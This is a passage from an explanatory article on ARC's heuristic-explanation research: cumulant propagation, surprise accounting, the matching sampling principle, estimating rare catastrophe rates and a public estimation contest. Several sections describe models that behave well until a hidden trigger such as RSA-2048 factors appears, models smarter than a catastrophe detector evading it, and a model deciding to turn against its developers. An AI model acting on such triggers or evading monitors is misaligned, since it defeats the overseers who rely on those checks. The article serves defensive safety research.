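Cumulant propagation applies this idea to a whole calculation:

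1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which come from the input distribution.
2. Go through the calculation in order. For each new value, compute its cumulants from those of the values that feed into it.
3. Wherever a formula calls for a cumulant that nobody is tracking, put in zero.
4. At the end, read off the first cumulant of the output, which is the estimate of its average.

In a layered network, each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. The means and covariances of these sums can be calculated exactly from those of the activations. The layer then applies a non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If the sum doesn't follow a bell curve, higher cumulants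 are used to correct these values. The same calculation is then repeated for the next layer, using these results.

An argument *π* in this system is a list of cumulants to track. A large network has too many to track them all, so a good argument includes only the ones that matter. Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, reports that for most weight settings of a simple layered network, including more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate. ARC mainly uses the method to compete with random sampling.

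### Requirements that are hard to meet together

An estimator that accepted any argument would be no more reliable than a plausible story, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y* |
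| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that *X* is at least zero, the estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments come with it |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on *X* leaves its estimate unchanged |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | Without a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, the estimate of *XY* is the product of their estimates |

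The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The list still rules out some natural ideas, such as taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. If *A* and *B* are bits too complicated to prove anything about, this method assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of their four combinations. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

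Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1. *X* and *Y* have covariance 0.9, and so do *Y* and *Z*. Nobody has tracked the covariance of *X* and *Z*, so the method sets it to zero. It then estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)<sup>2</sup> as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though it is trivial to prove that a square is never negative.

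Replacing every impossible negative estimate with zero would make the estimator lose linearity, because the estimate for the square would be zero while the estimates for the separate terms of its expansion still added up to −1.2. In this case, a sensible repair is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which gives 0.42. But when the missing quantity is a higher cumulant, Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not know how to repair the estimate without an exponential slowdown. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

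Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains that the arguments used in practice are unlikely to be proofs. Requiring the language of arguments to be able to express every proof ensures that it is expressive enough, since such a language can express many other arguments too.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues explored a further requirement in 2024, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them. In the example with the digits, the estimate before anyone computes the first digit is 90. If *G* had to estimate what its answer would be after seeing that digit, it should again return 90, because the digit is as likely to come out high as low. In symbols, for a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ within it,

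*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′).

This condition mirrors the law of iterated expectations from probability theory, but it's of little help in designing an estimator. A programmer could satisfy it by having *G* recognise questions about its own output and handle them as a special case. The condition also constrains only what *G* returns when the question contains *G*'s own code, which makes it hard to use before anyone has written that code.

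The 2024 paper therefore tries a more concrete version, called accuracy. Over some collection of similar problems, an estimator's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with certain easily computed facts about each problem. This version had problems in both of the paper's test cases. One was estimating the average product of several related bell-curve variables. Finding an accurate simple (linear) estimator for this is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient method.

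The other test case was the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, one picks one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. If all the entries are positive, so is the permanent. An accurate estimator exists for the three facts the paper considers, but it sometimes gives negative answers when all the entries are positive. A more natural estimator avoids these impossible answers but isn't accurate. ARC therefore rejected accuracy and left open how to state the principle correctly.

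### Measuring how much an explanation explains

Even with a good estimator, one would still need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. A list of everything a network does on every input is correct but explains nothing. In 2024 ARC proposed to score explanations by surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another. The score is

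total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

and lower is better. The first term grows with the number of details in the explanation that just happen to be right, so it penalises length. The second falls as the explanation makes the behaviour more predictable.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

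| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so this one observation removes more than half the surprise while adding few bits to the explanation. Including the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and at first saves barely more than that. But combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR gate always does too. A table of all 256 outputs would also leave nothing unexplained, but the table itself would take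 256 bits, so it would save nothing.

The best explanation here is a proof, but in other cases it need not be. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. If a network has simply memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of its behaviour as long as no other explanation has a lower total score.

The circuit's designer had already checked that it always outputs TRUE. A reader asked how the method would apply to a claim that nobody knows to be true, such as "this model never does anything terrible". The reply, in the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, was to start from a claim that samples can support, such as that the model misbehaves less than once in a million cases, find the best explanation for it, and use that explanation to compute how likely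 misbehaviour is. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably arrive at the same 23-bit explanation, and could then deduce that it always outputs TRUE.

The bit counts depend on which options we consider and how likely we assume each one is. The final OR gate adds one bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would add two. A trained network has no such obvious list of options, and *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

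### Does everything surprising have a reason?

Looking for heuristic explanations would be futile if networks did surprising things for no reason. ARC is confident that they don't because of a principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

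The history of mathematics offers some support. The presumption of independence predicts that *a*<sup>3</sup> + *b*<sup>3</sup> = *c*<sup>3</sup> should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, including about one with *a* and *b* up to 100. It has none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula. The solutions are therefore not independent, and the absence of small ones rules out the rest. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic reason for this too, though it probably took them many decades.

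Christiano, Neyman and Xu also went through Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. From a random sample, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal definition of a heuristic argument to guard against their own bias.

Neyman set out a formal conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) so that there would be something to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Suppose such a circuit has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

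For a random-looking circuit, this would be an outrageous coincidence. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 10<sup>444</sup>. Yet some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

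The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm, *V*, that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, there is a reasonably short string that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no string makes *V* accept.

The string serves as a heuristic argument. *V* may accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance shows only that the property is plausible. The 99% is essential because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that short proofs exist for a huge range of statements that seem to have none.

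ARC believes the conjecture because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Neyman thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. He also reports that only some researchers share the intuition. A later post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

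Some coincidences are bound to happen because so many statements could turn out to be true. Hilton says the principle must therefore account for how complicated a statement is. For example, ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be, and none of those needs a reason. A reason would be needed only if more than that were true.

ARC might abandon the search for explanations of networks if the conjecture were false. A proof that it is true would be of limited help, because *V* could work by accepting strings unrelated to a circuit's structure, and a short explanation can exist without any practical way to find it.

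### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published a rival account of explanation in 2022. Its method, causal scrubbing, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what each part computes. If the hypothesis is right, a part's activations can be replaced with those from another input without hurting performance, as long as the part supposedly computes the same thing on both inputs. Parts that supposedly don't matter can take their activations from any input. The researchers make all the permitted replacements, choosing the inputs at random, and measure how much of the original performance remains.

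Causal scrubbing is close to the presumption of independence, as the example of the two random bits shows. If the hypothesis is that "*x*" and "*x* or *y*" are unrelated, causal scrubbing would take the value of "*x*" from one random input and the value of "*x* or *y*" from another. It would find both true 3/8 of the time instead of 1/2, and the drop shows that the hypothesis has left something out. A heuristic estimator gets the same 3/8 by multiplying the two probabilities, 1/2 and 3/4, without running anything.

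Researchers can already run causal scrubbing on real networks, without first settling what counts as an argument. But it relies on samples, so a hypothesis can pass even if it is wrong about something too rare to appear in them. It also measures only how much of the network's behaviour survives the replacements a hypothesis permits. The hypothesis that every part matters exactly as it is permits none, so it passes perfectly, whereas surprise accounting would count every detail against it.

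### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC thinks a list of a billion cumulants is worth having if an algorithm can compute something useful from it, even though readers might naturally object that a list which doesn't help people understand anything isn't an explanation. ARC also thinks it unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures inside a network that matter for safety. A method that requires human understanding would fail on any of those structures that people can't understand.

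Computer-checked proofs are a partial precedent. Some are far too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians trust them because they trust the verifier. This works because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

Heuristic arguments lack this protection. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone who knows that *A* = 1 and *B* = *C* = −1 presents only a proof that *A* = 1. The proof is correct, but it moves the estimate from 0 to 1, further from the true sum of −1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu found that someone who chooses arguments to mislead can usually succeed, and that letting two opponents take turns doesn't reliably fix the problem. They think the worst cases, in which the estimate never settles, may arise only for badly behaved quantities.

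This complicates Christiano's hope that people could use the results of a powerful search without trusting whatever ran it. An algorithm can check that each step of an unreadable argument is legitimate, but it can't determine from the argument alone what the search left out.

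## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling it

In 2025 ARC began to measure progress by whether an algorithm that reads an explanation of a network can estimate something about the network at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. This measure doesn't require first defining a good explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman writes that ARC had been interested in such estimates before but had no benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough. The benchmark is also directly useful for safety, because one of the things worth estimating is how often a model would do something catastrophic.

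### Training a model against the estimate

Neyman starts from a training scheme in which developers build a catastrophe detector, *C*, perhaps from a group of language models that investigate each output at length. One optimiser then adjusts a distribution of inputs, *D*, to maximise the rate of catastrophes, while another adjusts the weights of the model, *M*, to minimise it. This rate is the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over inputs *x* drawn from *D*. Developers can't rely on running the detector on every output once the model is in use, because it may take much longer to run than the model.

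This is a form of adversarial training in which the adversary proposes a distribution instead of a single bad input. This helps when nobody can produce the bad input. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A model might behave well until it sees those factors, which would prove to it that the date is later than its training. Developers can't show it the factors, but they can describe the distribution "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". ARC wants *D* to be flexible enough to include distributions like this one that nobody can sample from.

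One of the scheme's two serious weaknesses is that a model *M* smarter than the detector *C* could find catastrophic outputs that the detector misses. Neyman would address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector would then only need to be good enough that the model can't fool it without deliberately thinking about how to. A second algorithm, *A*, would return 1 whenever the detector returned 0 for an unusual reason, and developers would train the model to minimise the average of max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}. Nobody has built *A* yet.

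The other weakness is that the average is hard to compute when catastrophes are rare. ARC has concentrated on this problem.

### Three unlikely conditions

Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold. Each is true of one output in a million, and an analysis of the model, the detector and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this by sampling outputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples, or more than 30 years at a billion samples a second. But someone who knows how the detector is built can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples.

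Three million samples is the minimum, since a condition with a probability of one in a million turns up only about once in a million samples. Estimating each probability to within about 10% takes a hundred times as many, or 300 million. The three errors would combine into an error of about 17% in the product, which is still very accurate for such a small number. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> samples to do as well.

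This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single event inside the model, such as a decision to turn against its developers, made all three true, the real probability could be as high as 10<sup>−6</sup>, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation of the model would have to include this common cause.

### The matching sampling principle

Real networks are much more complicated than three separate conditions, so ARC has stated a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP). Let *M*<sub>θ</sub> be a network with weights *θ*, with the catastrophe detector included as its last stage. In its first form, the conjecture is that every architecture (the design of a network, without any particular weights) has an estimator *G* that works for all possible weights. For any *θ* there is an explanation *π*, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of *θ*,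 such that for every tolerance *ε* above zero:

1. *G* runs in at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network on 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup> inputs.
2. The squared error of its estimate is at most *ε*<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output.
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from random sampling. If *ε* is 0.01, sampling means running the network on 10,000 random inputs and averaging the outputs. For a network that answers yes half the time, the typical error is half a percentage point. *G* must be at least as accurate in a similar amount of time.

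As stated, this is too easy to satisfy. The explanation could consist of the sentence "the average output is 0.37", and *G* could copy out the number. Neyman closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a context *c*. The explanation is fixed first and the context is then chosen at random, so *G* has to answer a question that the explanation couldn't anticipate. The second condition becomes

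E<sub>*c*</sub>[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)])<sup>2</sup>] ≤ *ε*<sup>2</sup> E<sub>*c*</sub>[Var<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)]].

If the context is 300 bits long, there are 2<sup>300</sup> possible contexts, and no explanation of permitted length could list an answer for each. The error is an average over contexts because some may be too hard. A context could be a complicated computer program, for example, and an explanation written beforehand would not describe how that program works.

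### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The third condition rules out sampling. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, and the only explanation available is a crude argument that its average output is 0. *G* runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling algorithm would estimate the average as 1, but according to *Competing with sampling*, *G* should return 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. The runs establish the output for those 100 inputs but give no structural reason to expect the same output for the others. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but *G* should not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

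This seems unreasonable, since anyone would bet that the next output will be 1. But the same reasoning would fail on a model that starts misbehaving only in 2032.

A mechanistic estimator may still run the network. Neyman imagines a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, although a simple argument gives 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. It might arise because several gates share an input, which the explanation could include. Or the output might depend on only the first ten bits, with 49% of their 1,024 combinations giving a 1 just by chance. In that case, the explanation should identify which bits matter, but it can't account for the 49%, so *G* has to calculate that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

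The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If *G* can check only 512 combinations, it should count those exactly and treat the rest as coin flips. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The improvement is small because the network has little structure to exploit. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks like this will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

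ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is not fully formal. Neyman loosely describes a mechanistic estimate as one deduced from the network's structure. He also offers a rule of thumb, which he calls "not entirely correct", that such an estimate avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. He thinks ARC's views on what counts as mechanistic are still firm enough to guide its research.

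### Train and explain

Explanations are of little use if nobody can find them, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm *T* turns a string of random bits, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples, into a trained network. ARC conjectures that for every *T* there is an explaining algorithm *E* that turns the same bits into an explanation in at most a constant multiple of the time *T* takes. The error bound in this version is an average over training runs as well as contexts. *E* would follow the training and build up the explanation alongside the network. If this took as long as the training, it would double the total computing time, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

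*G* doesn't have to check that the explanation is true, even though a misleading choice of arguments can make an estimator inaccurate. Neyman describes a case in which requiring a check would be too strict. A training algorithm might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. *E* can detect this but has no short proof of it, so *G* has to accept the explanation without verifying it. The guarantee about *E* is supposed to make the estimates accurate, but it covers the average training run, so the estimate for one particular model could still be badly wrong.

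Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) illustrate how bold the conjecture is with a chess example in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. If the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

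### Random half-spaces

ARC first tried the principle on a geometry problem. A flat boundary through the centre of a sphere divides it in half. Given *k* such boundaries, placed at random in *n* dimensions, the problem is to find the fraction of the sphere that lies on the chosen side of all of them. This fraction is also how often a single-layer network outputs only zeros.

The presumption of independence gives 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is right on average but can be wrong for a particular set of boundaries. For example, two half-circles whose centres are 90 degrees apart overlap in a quarter of the circle, which matches this estimate. If their centres are 60 degrees apart, they overlap in a third.

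ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each boundary in turn, it sets the function to zero on the wrong side, then replaces the result with the closest polynomial of a fixed low degree. After the last boundary, it calculates the exact average of the final polynomial. The straightforward way to find these polynomials takes time proportional to 1/*ε*<sup>4</sup>, which is too slow to compete with sampling. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup> by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which suit bell-curve distributions.

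This case needs no explanation because random boundaries have no structure to explain. *Competing with sampling* reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC extended it to estimate how often a random logical formula is true and to estimate the permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1. ARC later described the approach as relatively general for averages of random products. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for boundaries that point in some directions more often than others, or for boundaries chosen by a learning algorithm.

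### Wide random networks

The 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues moves on to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layered networks of weighted sums and non-linear functions. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are drawn at random from bell curves. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, whereas most theory of random networks averages over all the networks one might have drawn.

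The method is cumulant propagation, which ARC proposed in 2022. Tracking one further order of cumulants divides the squared error by roughly the width of the network, *n*, and multiplies the computing time by roughly the same factor. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues had to correct a flaw in the simple version of the method. In a wide random network, two different neurons are almost unrelated, so the method can approximate their relationship with little error. But a neuron is perfectly related to itself, and the same approximation causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The improved method separately calculates the terms that relate a neuron to itself. Without this correction and a smaller one, the method no longer matched sampling on wide networks.

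For a network of width *n*, sampling to accuracy *ε* takes time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>/*ε*<sup>2</sup>, because each of the 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup> runs multiplies *n* × *n* weight matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy in time proportional to *n*/*ε*<sup>2</sup>, a factor of *n* faster. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, the non-linear functions are polynomials, and the required accuracy rises with the width. It also leaves constant factors unspecified, so it guarantees that the algorithm is faster at some large enough width, but not at any given width.

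ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested its algorithm on actual networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

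### Tiny probabilities and the error of the estimate

None of this yet helps with catastrophes, because an estimate can be as accurate as sampling and still be useless for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million and *ε* is 0.01, so that *G* can run for as long as 10,000 samples would take. The variance of an event this rare is about equal to its probability, so the principle allows a typical error of 0.01 × √(10<sup>−6</sup>) = 10<sup>−5</sup>, ten times the probability that *G* is supposed to estimate. An algorithm that returned zero for every network would be off by only 10<sup>−6</sup>, well within the allowed error.

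ARC replies that the principle sets a minimum for the worst case. Neyman expects the algorithms to do substantially better on trained networks than any bound ARC can prove. The example of the three unlikely conditions shows how this could happen, since its errors are proportional to the probabilities and stay small even when the product is tiny. I find this a reasonable answer to the claim that rare events are out of reach in principle. But it means that proving the matching sampling principle would not by itself give a trustworthy estimate of a catastrophe rate, so evidence about rare events has to come from elsewhere.

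The first experiments were not encouraging for ARC's approach. Gabriel Wu (not the Wu of the 2026 paper) and Jacob Hilton compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular, very unlikely word. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare word, oversamples them, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's scores for possible words on ordinary inputs, and uses it to calculate how often the rare word would score highest. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the bad behaviour, which is infeasible if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048.

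Wu and colleagues also studied this problem in their random networks. They replaced the last step with a threshold, so that the network returned 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and grouped the networks by how rarely they returned 1. Their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 samples would. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability of returning 1 drops below 1 in 5,695. At a probability 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000, sampling's typical error is ten times the true value, while the algorithm's error was under 30%. The algorithm remained more accurate than every method they compared it with until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

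This is ARC's best evidence that an estimate can account for events too rare to sample, but it comes from an easy kind of rare event. The values in a wide random network nearly follow a bell curve, and the algorithm tracks small departures from that curve. A value above 3 is at the far end of the curve. A model with a hidden trigger might instead produce ordinary values on almost every input and a completely different value when the trigger appears, and the distribution of the ordinary values might not reveal that the trigger exists.

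The algorithm's estimates are also differentiable, so a training process can calculate how to change each weight to lower them. ARC calls this mechanistic training. If ordinary training never samples a dangerous event, the model learns nothing about avoiding it, but a good enough estimate would still account for the event. ARC thinks that good mechanistic estimates for the most advanced models would make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training, even if a model behaved well on every training input.

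The only demonstration so far is small and doesn't involve rare events. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by lowering the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm's guarantees apply only to random networks, and a network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn.

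### Depth, time and realistic inputs

That restriction to untrained networks is the most serious limit on the results, and ARC is still looking for a way to extend them to trained ones. The method also loses its advantage over sampling as random networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and between 10-fold and 100-fold with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* the highest order tracked. With *K* = 3, going from four layers to 32 would multiply this bound by 8<sup>3</sup> = 512. They don't know how to match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or how to reach ever greater accuracy on a network of fixed width.

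The savings are also measured in arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC reports that its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because it did not seriously try to optimise them for real hardware. Most of the running time goes to steps that account for a small share of the operations. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming could fix this.

Finally, the method needs a formula for the input distribution, such as the one for a bell curve. There is no such formula for what people type into a chatbot. Neyman suggests treating a generative model, which turns random noise into realistic inputs, as the first part of the network. The estimate would then apply to the inputs this model produces, which may differ from what people type, and the generative model would be a second large trained network to explain.

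### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened its estimation problem to the public in a contest run with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates each neuron's average activation. The program may use a "white-box" method, which uses the weights, or a "black-box" method, which only runs the network and looks at the outputs. But ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms will not use sampling at all.

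AIcrowd scores each program by its squared error on the last layer, reduced if the program uses fewer operations than the limit. In both main phases, the limit was enough for about 65,000 ordinary samples. The organisers changed the shape of the networks between rounds, and the most successful methods changed with it.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | Methods that did well |
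|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Variants of ARC's cumulant method, combined with small learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations on sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant methods, on the public leaderboard in September |

This fits the conjecture about (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, because sampling did best in the round where the networks were deepest for their width. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like ARC's more competitive. They didn't wait to see whether anyone would overcome the problem at the earlier shape. The Phase 2 figures are therefore good evidence about wide networks but don't reverse the Phase 1 result.

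*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a Phase 1 sampling entry that ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, chosen so that averaging over them gives the exact mean of any polynomial up to degree five. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic entry, based on ARC's paper, that scored about ten times worse than skye_nygaard's.

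In Phase 2 the position was reversed. 504aldo, a one-person team in about tenth place in September, reported in *Everything we tried* that its cumulant method scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted operations at this size, so 504aldo spent most of its effort compressing it. Some shortcuts failed badly. Each layer adds its own departure from the bell curve, and leaving out even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the final error. 504aldo did not know how the leading entries worked. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction, a use of AI that ARC had encouraged.

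These scores come from the public leaderboard, which doesn't decide the prizes. Entries closed on 17 October, and the organisers rank the teams by running one chosen program from each team on unseen networks.

The entries also show that the meaning of "mechanistic" is still unclear. skye_nygaard's method passes Neyman's rule of thumb because it involves no random sampling, yet it treats a small set of inputs as representative of the rest. 504aldo's program never runs the network whose behaviour it estimates. But one of its biggest improvements, which halved the error, replaces most of the fourth-order calculation with a simple multiple of the covariances, and 504aldo chose the multiples by fitting them to eight other networks. Why this works is an open question. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, say that ARC is less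 interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, but leave the decision to ARC's discretion.

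## Finding explanations for trained models

The networks in ARC's contest had random weights, as did nearly all the networks in its published results. A random network has no structure to explain, so an estimator needs only its weights. But any model capable of causing a catastrophe will have been trained. Training gives a network a great deal of structure, so the estimator also needs an explanation that describes this structure.

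### What training adds

Small effects in a random network tend to cancel. Suppose the last step of a network adds up contributions from 10,000 neurons, each containing one unit of some complicated relationship among the inputs. If the signs are random, most of these units cancel and the total is about 100. Training can make all the signs agree, which raises the total to 10,000. An estimator could safely ignore this relationship before training, but not afterwards.

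ARC's cumulant method depends on this cancellation, because it tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve. Hilton, writing for the Alignment Research Center in May 2026, explained that specific, more complicated departures can become much more important in a trained network. Even a layer of 256 neurons contains about 370 billion different groups of six, so the estimator can't track every departure and needs some way to identify the ones that matter.

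Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but did not fully understand it. Christiano said in 2026 that explaining the whole collection would be a huge milestone for ARC.

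### Building the explanation alongside the network

Under ARC's "train and explain" plan, an algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Hilton compares this to a proof by induction. The results on random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales less well than training does.

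A finished network may be impossible to analyse, but its structure enters the weights gradually, so it is important to watch the training. Michael Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, described the rough idea as adding each fact to the explanation when the model learns it. If the model later planned to use a chemical reaction unknown to human scientists, the estimated risk of catastrophe would account for that reaction.

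This requires ARC's algorithm to run from the start of training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then train it for particular jobs. The explanation would have to begin with next-word prediction and be general enough to adapt later to questions about catastrophes. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who came up with the nanobot example, pointed out that if a company is only adding further training to a model it built years ago, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

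ARC's best guess is that the explanation should be a kind of compression. A trained network's weights would be very unusual as a random draw from a bell curve, but they might be typical of a more structured distribution. If the explanation supplied that distribution, methods that work on typical networks might also work on the trained one. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of AlphaZero's weights. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so Winer suggests a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

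Hilton doesn't think the compression idea works quite as stated. For example, a network might first apply a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the result rather than of the weights. It's also unclear whether an algorithm could find the compression as quickly as training finds the network. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

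### A network with one trained layer

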